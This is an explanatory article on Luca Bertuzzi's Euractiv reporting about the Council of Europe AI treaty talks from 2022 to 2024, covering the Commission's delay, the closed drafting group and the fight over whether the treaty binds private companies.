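# Luca Bertuzzi's reporting on the Council of Europe AI treaty negotiations, 2022–2024

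## The reporter, the treaty talks and the delay of 2022

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments negotiated it between 2022 and March 2024 and told the public little about their positions. Several disclosures about the talks appeared on Euractiv, a Brussels news site covering EU politics, where Luca Bertuzzi ran the technology desk. The stories described a European Commission trying to delay the talks, an American push to hold the drafting in private and then to exempt private companies, and a treaty timetable that ended up following that of the EU's own AI law.

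Bertuzzi became an editor at Euractiv in April 2021, the month the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act. He had studied in Bologna and at the London School of Economics and worked as a freelance journalist and consultant, according to his next employer's announcement, printed by Talking Biz News (2024). He made his name with leaked drafts of the AI Act. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who interviewed him about the Act, introduced him as "widely regarded as the leading source" on its negotiations. Bertuzzi called an article of early February 2024 his last for Euractiv, so his work there does not cover the final weeks of the Convention talks, which ended in March. In June 2024 he joined MLex, a subscription service for regulatory news, as senior AI correspondent. *MLex's Bertuzzi departing for Euronews* (Roush, 2026) reported on 31 March 2026 that he was leaving to become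 chief political correspondent at Euronews.

Bertuzzi's working method is easiest to see in Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), published on 6 June. He reproduced a US amendment word for word and marked it as "seen by EURACTIV". He relied on one anonymous person for the suggestion that the treaty's secretariat may have hoped Washington would pay for outreach. He gave no source for the secretariat's indulgence towards the US idea beyond the phrase "EURACTIV understands". The amendment deserves more trust than the suggested motive, because readers can later compare its text with published drafts but mostly can't check what an unnamed person says about someone else's motives.

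### Who negotiated, and how a draft becomes law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg with 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. It is separate from the European Union and from the Council of the EU, the Brussels body where ministers from EU governments make law. The Council of Europe's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe have joined some of its other treaties, notably the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

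A preparatory committee worked on AI from 2019 and delivered a list of possible treaty elements in December 2021. The Committee on AI (CAI) took over in January 2022. Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, reconstructed the talks in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). By his account, the 46 member states held the votes. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended on behalf of business, listed the other participants in a note, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022): six observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States), organisations such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO, companies, and the civil society and research bodies that the committee had admitted. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission and the US dominated the negotiations, though the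 US had no vote and the Commission had none of its own.

The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, gives the order to write a treaty. On 30 June 2022 it told the Committee on AI, which already had a drafting deadline of 15 November 2023, to proceed "speedily" with a binding text. The chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, then circulated a first text, known as a zero draft. Delegations negotiated it in plenaries, which accredited civil society and company observers could attend, and from early 2023 also in a drafting group that excluded those observers.

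When the committee finishes, the text goes back to the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the Convention on 17 May and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. A state becomes legally bound only by ratifying, and the Convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU, for example, signed on the first day but did not ratify until 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

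The AI Act is an EU regulation that classifies AI systems by risk and sets common rules for them across the 27 EU countries. It entered into force in August 2024, but in 2022 the European Parliament and the EU's governments were still negotiating it. The EU was regulating its single market, while the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, was writing a human rights treaty on AI that countries far outside the EU could join.

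### The October 2022 story

In October 2022 Euractiv reported that the Commission had "managed to postpone discussions" on the treaty while it sought a mandate to negotiate for the whole EU, and that more delay might follow. The wording comes from two sentences that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) quoted without attribution below its copy of a protest statement. They look like the opening of the article. *Highlights from the Past Week*, a digest by the German internet industry association eco, gave the same account that month. In June 2023 Euractiv said its story had revealed that the Commission had "managed to buy some time".

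The Commission had also asked EU countries in August to hold back from the talks until it had its mandate. This is the weakest-attested part of the report, since the request itself does not seem to have become public and is not in the quotations and summaries above. It is plausible, though, because the Commission formally asked the Council of the EU that same month to name it as the Union's negotiator, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), of 18 August.

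The Commission relied on Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the EU alone may conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". It cited case law of the EU's Court of Justice under which an agreement can do this when it covers an area already largely covered by EU law. It then listed EU rules relevant to AI systems, including those on product safety, services, data protection and non-discrimination. The case law also covers foreseeable developments in EU law, so the Commission could count the AI Act, which was then a bill sixteen months old. If the argument holds, EU governments could not negotiate individually in Strasbourg on rules that the EU was still settling.

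The effect was visible at the committee's plenary of 21–23 September. According to the secretariat's minutes (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report*, 2023), the EU delegation declared strong support for the treaty but described a problem with timing. Until the mandate came, neither the Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the zero draft, though they could ask questions. As a result, 27 of the 46 voting members began the first reading of the text without an official position.

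That plenary nevertheless took place, and delegations read through the preamble and four of the draft's five chapters. The next one was postponed. In August the Commission had still listed it for 23–25 November, but the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), of 23 September, put it on 11–13 January 2023. Neither the list nor the minutes include a reason. *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), by Global Partners Digital, a rights group with observer status in the committee, attributed the change to the EU's announcement. Euractiv was therefore right on the central point, and the postponement it reported amounted to seven weeks.

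### The mandate

EU governments took about three months to consider the Commission's request. Their telecommunications working party discussed it in September. The Czech presidency, which chaired the work, drafted two compromise versions in October, and the working party finished on 27 October. The Council of the EU adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) on 21 November, two days before the plenary was originally due to open. Keeping the November date would have left the Commission with a mandate but almost no time to agree a position with the 27 member states.

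The governments gave the Commission a narrower mandate than it had wanted. They authorised it to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, where the EU alone may act, and required it to report regularly to the working party. Member states kept their own seats in the talks but had to support the EU negotiator, and the governments specified that national security remains each country's sole responsibility. The Czech presidency's October text, the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), also had the EU aim for an "open, inclusive, and transparent" process with meaningful participation by civil society. By then, the committee had already decided to set up the drafting group.

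In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission welcomed the governments' swift work but called the restriction to exclusive competence "legally incorrect". It added that, judging by the zero draft, the entire treaty might fall under exclusive competence anyway, in which case the restriction would remove nothing. The two sides never really settled this. In July 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for MLex in *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* that the Commission and EU countries were fighting over who had the power to sign, and that most governments doubted the EU could do so by early September. The EU signed on 5 September.

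### Protest, and the question of intent

Eight observer organisations protested against the EU's September statement. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, they wrote that it "essentially suspends" the participation of EU states. They accepted that EU states needed to coordinate, but not that they had to stop negotiating to do so. They argued that the ministries working on the AI Act dealt mainly with the internal market, while those in Strasbourg were responsible for fundamental rights, so "aligning" the two texts would shrink the treaty. They also rejected an EU proposal to spend the waiting time on less consequential provisions such as the preamble. Their largest worry was that the Commission might be unable to negotiate until the EU institutions had finished the AI Act. This would delay nearly half of the Council of Europe's members, which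 are outside the EU and would not be covered by the Act.

The difference in purpose does not answer the Commission's legal argument, which depends on overlap between the rules. The rules did overlap, since the zero draft covered public and private providers and users of AI and sorted systems by level of risk, much as the AI Act did. The Commission was not obviously slow before August either, since it asked for its mandate seven weeks after the Committee of Ministers had ordered a binding treaty. But the Council of Europe's staff were uneasy. At a meeting of the committee's bureau on 4 November, recorded in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022), the director Jan Kleijssen called the EU's work "parallel" to the committee's and reminded the meeting that the ministers' deadlines legally bound the member states.

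The Commission's need for a mandate does not show that it delayed the talks deliberately. The best evidence that it did came three years later, from the GPPi study. Hoxtell conducted seven interviews in July and August 2025, with a government participant in the talks, two members of the committee's bureau, a civil society representative, a Commission representative, an AI expert and a private sector representative. He concluded that Commission officials "purposefully slowed" the negotiations until they had their mandate, citing two of the interviews. One was with the civil society representative, whose side had protested at the time. The other was with the Commission representative, which makes the finding much stronger because the Commission is unlikely to invent such an account of itself. Two interviews are still limited evidence, and people remember selectively after three years. But Hoxtell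 bases this point on the interviews and does not cite Euractiv for it, so it counts as separate confirmation. For parts of the later story, he relies on two Bertuzzi articles, so agreement between his study and Bertuzzi's reporting proves less there.

It is less certain how long the slowdown was meant to last. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, a critical essay published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog in January 2023, says the Commission told its delegates to slow the work until the AI Act was complete, a much bigger demand than waiting for a mandate. But ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that Commission representatives "contributed actively to the negotiations" at that month's plenary, which does not fit a continued boycott. Hoxtell, however, says serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. There is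 good evidence of a deliberate slowdown up to November 2022, but the evidence from 2022 cannot establish whether officials also hoped for the longer delay that followed.

### What survives of the articles

Euractiv's original pages are hard to open today. Of the later stories, only the June 2023 article is available elsewhere in apparently complete form, as a repost on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The poster mentions a summary by the AI model Claude, but the text that follows has the quotations, subheadings and house style of a complete news story. The repost has no byline, but Hoxtell's reference list credits the article to Bertuzzi.

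Euractiv recapped its January 2023 story on the exclusion of civil society that June, and reframe[Tech], a project of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, summarised it in January 2024. According to the summary, the US succeeded in excluding observer states from the drafting, which cannot be right because the US was itself an observer. The early 2024 story on private companies survives in quotations by Hoxtell, who names Bertuzzi as the author. It is apparently also the source for Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which wrongly gives the EU 46 member states. Hoxtell dates Bertuzzi's story 18 April 2024, which is probably wrong because that was a month after the negotiators had finished and well after Bertuzzi had left Euractiv.

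No reporter's name appears in any trace of the October 2022 and January 2023 stories. Bertuzzi led four reporters, according to his MLex staff profile, *Luca Bertuzzi*, and any of them could have written or co-written either story. It is safest to credit those two stories to Euractiv and the articles of June 2023 and early 2024 to Bertuzzi.

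## January 2023: civil society is shut out of the drafting

On 17 January 2023, four days after the Committee on AI ended its third plenary, Euractiv published "US obtains exclusion of NGOs from drafting AI treaty". Members of the US House of Representatives later cited the article in a letter about the US delegation's position (available from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs) and named Luca Bertuzzi as its author in a footnote. Other traces of the story have no byline, but the footnote is enough to credit him.

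Two other sites preserve most of the article. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quotes the central passage in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published a week later, and Biometric Update summarises the rest in *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. Bertuzzi reported that the US had asked for a drafting group without civil society "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". The committee never formally decided on this, but the secretariat put the proposal in the minutes "as if the decision had been taken". Anonymous sources told him that the US had pressured the secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature. According to Biometric Update, he also reported that the excluded groups could comment only once a draft existed and would not see the final text before the plenary adopted it.

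### What the committee closed

The drafting group consisted of "potential Parties" to the treaty, meaning the member states, the EU and observer states such as the US that might join. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explained that civil society groups and companies kept their seats in the plenary but could not attend the drafting group's sessions. At the January plenary, six organisations asked to be allowed at least to sit in silently, and the committee refused.

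According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, Schneider, as chair, offered them a procedure. The plenary would meet before and after every session of the drafting group. Everyone at the plenary before a session could propose wording. Within a few days of the session, everyone would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and could comment in writing and at the next plenary. If Bertuzzi wrote that observers would not see the final text before its adoption, his claim conflicts with these rules.

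Observers lost access to the bargaining between the two plenaries. They would see the resulting wording, but not which government had asked for a change or what it had given up in return. reframe[Tech]'s *Three facts about the Council of Europe’s international negotiations* (2024) makes the same complaint about the written comments, which observers could submit only without knowing who had proposed what. An advocacy group needs that information to decide which government to lobby. The restriction applied at once, since the drafting group took up the treaty's final provisions at that January meeting.

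### Who asked for it, and who decided

The official documents contradict the claim that the committee took no formal decision. According to the Council of Europe's list of decisions of 23 September 2022, the committee established a drafting group, limited it to potential parties and required it to report to the plenary. The committee adopted that list as the last item of its agenda. By 4 November, its bureau was planning the January session around the group "as agreed" in September, according to the Council of Europe.

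ICC, a business group that attended both meetings, gave a different account of September. It reported in January that the US had proposed the drafting group and that Canada and the United Kingdom had spoken in support. It added that there had been "no formal approval of the motion through consensus", but that the minutes had presented the motion as approved. The January plenary discussed the minutes at length. After the September meeting, ICC had not mentioned a drafting group to its members, and had suggested that they might form a working group to "follow and contribute to the drafting process". That would be an odd suggestion if ICC had just watched the committee decide to exclude companies from the drafting.

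Both accounts could be true. Perhaps nobody objected to the American proposal, the chair and secretariat took the silence as agreement, and the item passed with the rest of the list at the end of a three-day meeting. This is a guess, but it would explain why an organisation in the room did not notice a decision that appears in a document dated the same day. Bertuzzi's version is therefore a fair account of how some participants saw it, though the surviving part of his article does not mention that the committee had adopted a list that included the decision.

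His claim that the idea was American has better support. The secretariat's minutes of the September meeting, published by the Council of Europe, attribute the preference for a smaller group only to "some Delegations". ICC's report names the US. Its wording is close to Bertuzzi's, and since it has no exact date, ICC may have drawn on his article or been one of his sources. But the report also identifies countries that spoke for and against the closed group, which the surviving parts of the article do not, so ICC probably relied on its own notes. Hoxtell found that the UK and the US had pushed for confidentiality, with support from some EU countries. He cites his interviews with a civil society representative and a Commission representative, not Bertuzzi.

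The only evidence for the alleged pressure on the secretariat comes from Euractiv's anonymous sources. The bureau's November report shows that the Council of Europe was keen on American involvement. Kleijssen had just been to the United States, where senior officials "expressed great interest" in the committee's work. This fits the motive Bertuzzi described, but the officials' interest does not prove that the US government made threats.

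The headline overstates Washington's role. The US had no vote, and in January the voting members had a chance to reverse the decision. Four of their delegations supported letting observers follow the drafting more closely, and ICC names Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic. ICC reports that the UK and the EU then suggested keeping the closed group, and that the other countries unanimously agreed. EU countries held most of the votes, yet the outcome was far from the open process in the Czech presidency's October draft. According to Hoxtell, the Commission had at first favoured open drafting but gave way.

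The Council of Europe's list of decisions of 13 January records that the committee noted the observers' concerns and decided "not to revise" its earlier decision. The exclusion therefore had clear formal approval four days before Bertuzzi's article appeared, whatever had happened in September. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, described the meeting as "significant progress in defining the working methods".

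### Protests and leaks

The six organisations had written to Schneider before the January plenary: AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of International NGOs. The Conference reminded the committee of its special status within the Council of Europe. The excluded groups also appealed to the Council of Europe's own "standards on civil participation in political decision-making" in a petition that Biometric Update quotes from the Euractiv article.

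On 17 January CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials issued a public statement, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). In restrained terms, they said they were "concerned" about the exclusion after more than two years of constructive work and would keep commenting on the draft. The Verfassungsblog essay, by three CAIDP members, was angrier in tone. It called the decision "startling", blamed "non-Member States" for it and argued that it conflicted with the committee's terms of reference. The essay also noted that civil society took part when the Council of Europe modernised its data protection convention, so the organisation did not always draft treaties behind closed doors. It considered the cybercrime convention the wrong model because that treaty was meant to help police forces cooperate.

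By 28 January the protest had largely shifted to the content of the treaty. Seven organisations signed Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), in which they mention in passing that they are "not part of the drafting group". They wanted the treaty to cover companies and national security, prohibit some uses of AI and require public impact assessments. They also cited an EU court's judgment from that week on the transparency of committee meetings, but conceded that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

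Statewatch responded to the closure by publishing the zero draft, the draft risk assessment method and a compilation of comments from early September 2022. The compilation included submissions from governments, companies and civil society groups, so readers could see some of the positions that the closed group was meant to keep private. The UK, in comments marked as "initial official-level views", did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector, although several other delegations did. The Swiss authorities had asked for the draft to be made public. Statewatch's description of the draft needs some care, because it limits the rules to AI systems operated by the public sector, whereas ICC had read the same draft as covering private companies too.

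The article that accompanied the documents also quotes Euractiv as reporting that the Commission made its August request to EU countries in a letter, a detail missing from what survives of the October 2022 story.

When the fourth plenary opened on 1 February, Schneider complained of recent breaches of confidentiality, "including references having been made to specific positions of Delegations". He named no one in the Council of Europe's published account, but the description fits both Statewatch's documents and Bertuzzi's article. The secretariat raised the classification of the committee's papers from "restricted" to "confidential".

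At the same plenary, the committee told the secretariat to publish a draft after all. This was the revised zero draft of 6 January, released with a notice that the chair and secretariat had prepared it and that it did not reflect the outcome of the negotiations, as the Council of Europe reported in March. CAIDP places the release after the third plenary, but the committee decided on it at the fourth, on 3 February. The committee gave no reason, but the leak of the older text may well have made it pointless to keep the newer one secret. There was still no official public account of any country's position on the draft.

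### The case for closed drafting

Schneider defended the exclusion in January, saying that involving outsiders in a treaty did not mean opening "every single step" to them. He said that civil society, academics and companies had helped prepare the possible treaty elements, and that the committee's drafts built on that work. In February he added that delegates must be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". This comes close to confirming the motive Bertuzzi reported, but Schneider described it as a need of all governments, while Bertuzzi described it as a request from one.

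Officials gave Hoxtell similar reasons two years later. They said that a group of states alone would work faster and speak more candidly, and that leaks of information and positions had been complicating the talks. The argument about candour has some merit, because delegates find it harder to trade away a position they have defended in public. The leaks are less convincing as a reason for creating the group, because the committee set it up in September 2022 and the breaches in its records date from early 2023, after the observers had learned of their exclusion. Leaks can better explain why governments kept the group closed. Hoxtell's evidence for the leaks is an interview with a member of the committee's bureau and Bertuzzi's article of June 2023, so it is not independent confirmation.

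The tighter secrecy also hampered observers who respected it. A private sector representative told Hoxtell that classifying the drafts made it harder to collect comments from member companies. Civil society groups had little time to respond to new texts, and often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them.

For the first few months, the plenaries gave observers a regular opportunity to comment. The committee met in January, February, April and from 31 May to 2 June, and at the last of these meetings observers commented on all six substantive chapters, according to EEAS's *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*. But in June, Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the committee expected to hold four or five informal drafting meetings and only one more plenary, in late October, before adoption. Under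 Schneider's January procedure, each drafting meeting should have had a plenary before and after it. If the plan held, governments could settle the most disputed points over several closed sessions, and observers would not see the result until it was late to change it.

The committee kept to this plan over the summer. On 2 June it scheduled its next plenary for the second half of October, according to the Council of Europe, with informal drafting meetings due to start in July. Observers therefore had no plenary for nearly five months. But Euractiv's count of plenaries was too low. The Council of Europe says the bureau decided in mid-2023 to set dates for four. The October plenary led to another in December, with up to two more informal drafting meetings in between (Council of Europe documents list 14 and 22 November). The bureau also agreed to publish a consolidated draft one week after sending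 it to the committee. The draft came out in July, so observers had a current text for most of the gap between plenaries.

It is hard to measure how much difference their comments made. A government participant told Hoxtell that civil society arguments had influenced negotiating positions and some of the wording, especially in the explanatory report that accompanies the Convention. Officials have an interest in believing this because they had closed the process. But the civil society representative he interviewed also pointed to gains, including the language on environmental impact assessments in the explanatory report and the duty in Article 16 to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The bureau had already agreed in November 2022, before the drafting group first met, that the treaty should contain a general duty to carry out assessments of this second kind,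 so the observers may have done more to keep it in the treaty than to put it there.

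## The fight over private companies, 2023 to March 2024

According to Bertuzzi, one reason for closing the drafting was that the US had been trying since the start of the talks to keep private companies out of the Convention. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that the zero draft and its January 2023 revision applied to AI activities "undertaken by public or private actors". ICC had therefore read the zero draft correctly, and Statewatch had misread it.

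### The American opt-in

On 6 June 2023, Bertuzzi reported in Euractiv that the US, supported by the UK, Canada and Israel, wanted the Convention to bind only public bodies, which the EU opposed. At the plenary a week earlier, the Americans had presented a refined proposal, the opt-in. Bertuzzi quoted the clause, which would let a country, when signing or ratifying or at any later time, "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond AI systems designed, developed or used "by or on behalf of the Party".

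Suppose a welfare agency uses software to pick out benefit claims for investigation, and a supermarket chain uses software to screen job applicants. Under the opt-in, the Convention would cover the agency's software, even if a private contractor ran it. It would cover the supermarket's software only in countries that had declared that the Convention applied to private companies' own use of AI.

Bertuzzi pointed out that this is an unusual way to write a treaty, because countries that want an exception normally have to ask for one through a reservation or an opt-out. Reversing the default would spare Washington the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. He also contrasted the US position with the committee's mandate to write a "transversal" (cross-cutting) instrument. That comparison is a little selective. Under the same mandate, as CAIDP reproduces it,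 the text should also be "conducive to innovation, and open to participation by non-member States", which the Americans could cite in their favour.

No public record confirms the clause. In April 2025 the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory documents, including the positions of individual states, are not publicly accessible. But a government participant in the talks gave Hoxtell much the same account of the US position. Washington would accept binding rules for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf, and insisted that it could sign only with an opt-in. Hoxtell lists Canada, Japan and the UK as its supporters, while Bertuzzi lists Israel instead of Japan.

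A month after the article, the Council of Europe published a new draft that no longer regulated companies directly. Stoyanova dates the change to this text but cannot say which governments asked for it. Meta, Microsoft and IBM had all taken part in the talks, but company representatives seem to have relaxed after the July draft, when private sector attendance at plenaries fell considerably, according to Hoxtell. American companies expected no new rules from the treaty itself, and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

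### The Commission resists, then offers an opt-out

The question was still open on 18 December, when the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three versions of Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope. Option A did not distinguish between public and private AI systems. Option B applied the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them, and required each country to take "appropriate steps" regarding private entities. Option C covered both sectors, but a later chapter required "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for the public sector and steps to "address progressively" the risks from private entities. Unlike the American clause, none of the three made coverage depend on a country's declaration.

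On 10 January 2024 Euractiv published "EU prepares to push back on private sector carve-out from international AI treaty". CAIDP preserves the title and date, but not the author. According to Digital Watch's summary, *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the US still wanted to exempt companies automatically and let each country decide whether to include them. The Commission planned to reject this because it would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law.

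The summary does not explain the legal argument, but there is a plausible basis for it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments must refrain from causing harm themselves and also have "positive obligations" to protect people from certain harms by private parties. A new human rights treaty that covered only the public sector would be narrower than the law it was supposed to apply to AI. This doesn't quite show that an opt-in would be illegal, since countries already bound by the older duties would have remained bound by them.

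The Commission then proposed its own compromise, the opt-out. Bertuzzi covered it in the early 2024 story that Hoxtell quotes, "EU Commission's last-minute attempt to keep private companies in world's first AI treaty". Under the opt-out, the Convention would cover both the welfare agency and the supermarket chain by default. A government could exempt the supermarket, but only by taking a visible step. The Commission also wanted time limits on the exemptions, according to *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024), an article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review.

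The date of Bertuzzi's article is uncertain, since the one Hoxtell gives is probably wrong. On 10 January Euractiv was still describing the Commission as resisting the American plan. A Euractiv report of about 1 February apparently described the opt-out as revealed by the site. Bertuzzi therefore most likely published the article between those dates, around the plenary of 23–26 January, though "revealed" could also refer to the February report itself.

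Both proposals would have let the US exempt its companies. The remaining dispute was over the default and whether a government would have to exempt its companies publicly. The default mattered because a government that made no declaration would have had to apply the treaty to its companies only under the opt-out.

### The arguments

The limits of presidential power strongly influenced the American position. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, so US negotiators had no comprehensive law to build on, and the Biden administration could act only within existing statutes. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Congress had already authorised the executive to set terms for government contractors, which explains why the Americans were willing to let the treaty cover them. Hoxtell also reports that the administration saw value in a treaty that covered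 only government use. It hoped to establish what democracies should and should not do with AI, partly to help in its rivalry with China.

The other argument for flexibility was that it would bring in more countries. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania preferred a widely signed treaty to a more ambitious one with less support, according to the National Law Review article. Hoxtell gives the same list, but he cites that article and Bertuzzi's alongside an interview, so he is not a fully independent source. If the list is right, at least eight of the governments the Commission was negotiating for were already inclined to give way.

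US industry groups wanted their government to keep its position. On 24 January, during the plenary, the Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they warned against "relinquishing the US's regulatory authority to an unelected European body" while Congress was considering hundreds of bills and the states more than 170. They feared that binding rules would clash with the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House. They also expected discrimination against American companies, noting that five of the six "gatekeepers" regulated under the EU's Digital Markets Act were American.

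The groups' point about timing was reasonable and matched the administration's own difficulty. Their other arguments were weaker. The treaty would bind the US only if the US ratified it, which requires the Senate's consent, and American lawmakers would still write the rules for American companies. The Council of Europe has no responsibility for the Digital Markets Act, which is EU law. The groups wrote their letter in response to a rival appeal from CAIDP, according to a Politico Pro item that SIIA reposted as *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. That headline gets the industry's position backwards, since the groups wanted Blinken to keep companies out of the treaty.

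The Commission and civil society groups argued that a treaty limited to governments would miss much of the harm. A Commission representative told Hoxtell that AI threatens human rights regardless of who deploys it, and that the treaty had to show that companies have responsibilities too, even if countries could choose how to enforce them. About fifty organisations, including the European Broadcasting Union and Reporters Without Borders, signed an appeal dated 5 March, ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which pointed out that private companies provide most AI systems and often use them as well. In the full text, available as ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, the signatories warned of a "blank check" for companies, including Big Tech. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial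 Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told delegates that a treaty without the private sector would ignore the greatest current risk to public safety.

Neither appeal measures how much of the harm comes from companies, but the supermarket example shows why leaving companies out of the treaty would be serious. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses a job whether the employer is public or private. The best reply is that governments hold powers that companies lack, such as policing and cutting off benefits, so a treaty on those uses alone would still be worth having. That supports accepting a narrow treaty if the alternative is none, but gives little reason to prefer it to a broader one.

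### The January deadlock and the claims about motive

The plenary of 23–26 January did not settle the matter. Euractiv's report of about 1 February survives in two versions, neither with a byline. One is the Digital Watch summary of the deadlock, which seems to follow this report and not the "last-minute" article. The other is *Softening Stance*, a reworded copy on an AI news site. According to *Softening Stance*, neither side would move, and only the opt-in and the opt-out remained under discussion. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, adds that the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The UK is a member state and had a vote, though Akin counts it as an observer.

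Euractiv's anonymous sources also made several claims about why the American position was doing so well. In June 2023 one suggested that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the new treaty, as it already did for the cybercrime convention. Nothing published since has confirmed this. Hoxtell describes the Council as short of money after it expelled Russia, which would make that hope understandable. But he found no link between funding and the private sector clause, and in late 2025 he was still unsure whether the Council would have money for further outreach and training.

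The February report contained a more serious accusation from insiders, who said that the chair, Thomas Schneider, and the secretariat had sided with the US and other observer states and pushed opposing views aside. They also pointed out that an American signature would be a diplomatic success for the Council of Europe and for Switzerland, whose former president Alain Berset was running to lead the organisation. Berset won in June 2024, but his win is not evidence of how Schneider ran the meetings.

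Neither version of the report includes a reply from Schneider or the secretariat. In an essay later that year, which Hoxtell quotes, Schneider argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible" and leave countries room to adapt obligations to their own laws. He was defending the kind of treaty the Americans wanted, without addressing whether he had been impartial. The insiders may have been describing a chair who favoured a compromise because he expected the talks to fail without it, and some of them had presumably lost the argument.

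The remaining claim was that Washington would sign without ratifying, which would let it present itself as acting on AI and human rights without accepting binding language that might become a precedent at the United Nations. The prediction has held up well so far. The US signed on 5 September 2024, and Hoxtell considered ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* also describes Senate approval of any major new human rights treaty as hard to imagine. The motive is much harder to establish, because an administration can sincerely want a treaty and still know that it doesn't have the votes.

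### The deal of 14 March 2024

The last plenary took place in the second week of March. By then Euractiv was no longer the only outlet covering the negotiations. GIXtools' *US pushes to weaken international human rights treaty*, a repost of a Computerworld article, cites a Politico report that the US, with British, Canadian and Japanese support, was close to getting companies exempted. The Commission and the US delegation negotiated scope mostly between themselves, and the committee held a late-evening plenary on the disputed points. It reached agreement on 14 March, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*.

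Under Article 3(1)(a) of the adopted text, published by the Council of Europe, each country must apply the Convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". This covers the welfare agency's software and any contractor who runs it. Under paragraph 1(b), each country "shall address risks and impacts" from other private actors, such as the supermarket chain, in keeping with the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare how it will do this, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". CADE adds that a country may change its declaration at any time.

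Those other measures can be modest. The official explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, says that countries do not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. One country could therefore give rejected job applicants a legal right to an explanation, while another could try to meet its duty by promoting a voluntary code for recruiters. The code might give applicants nothing they could enforce in court.

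Even so, Article 3 differs from the clause Bertuzzi had published nine months earlier. The American opt-in would have let a government ignore the private sector completely, whereas Article 3 requires it to do something about the risks and declare which route it is taking. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing the declaration, and EU resistance with the coverage of companies that work for public bodies. The second claim is doubtful because the leaked American clause already included systems used on a government's behalf. The December draft is a better guide to where the compromise came from. The adopted article has the structure of option B, and its duty to "address" private sector risks closely resembles option C without the word "progressively".

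Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in "prevailed" thanks to American influence. The National Law Review article also calls the US option victorious, though it ends by saying that neither side clearly won. Both are right on the point that mattered most to Washington, since the US could join without promising to apply the treaty's obligations to its companies. But Hoxtell goes too far when he writes that the treaty excludes private sector applications, because paragraph 1(b) binds every country that ratifies.

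The Council of Europe described the outcome very differently. In its May 2024 announcement, which CAIDP reproduces, it said that the treaty covers the private sector and offers "two ways of complying", needed because legal systems differ. This is closer to the wording of Article 3. Stoyanova also treats both routes as binding and finds them hard to distinguish clearly. But the announcement doesn't mention that voluntary measures may be enough for one of the routes, which makes the two sound equally demanding.

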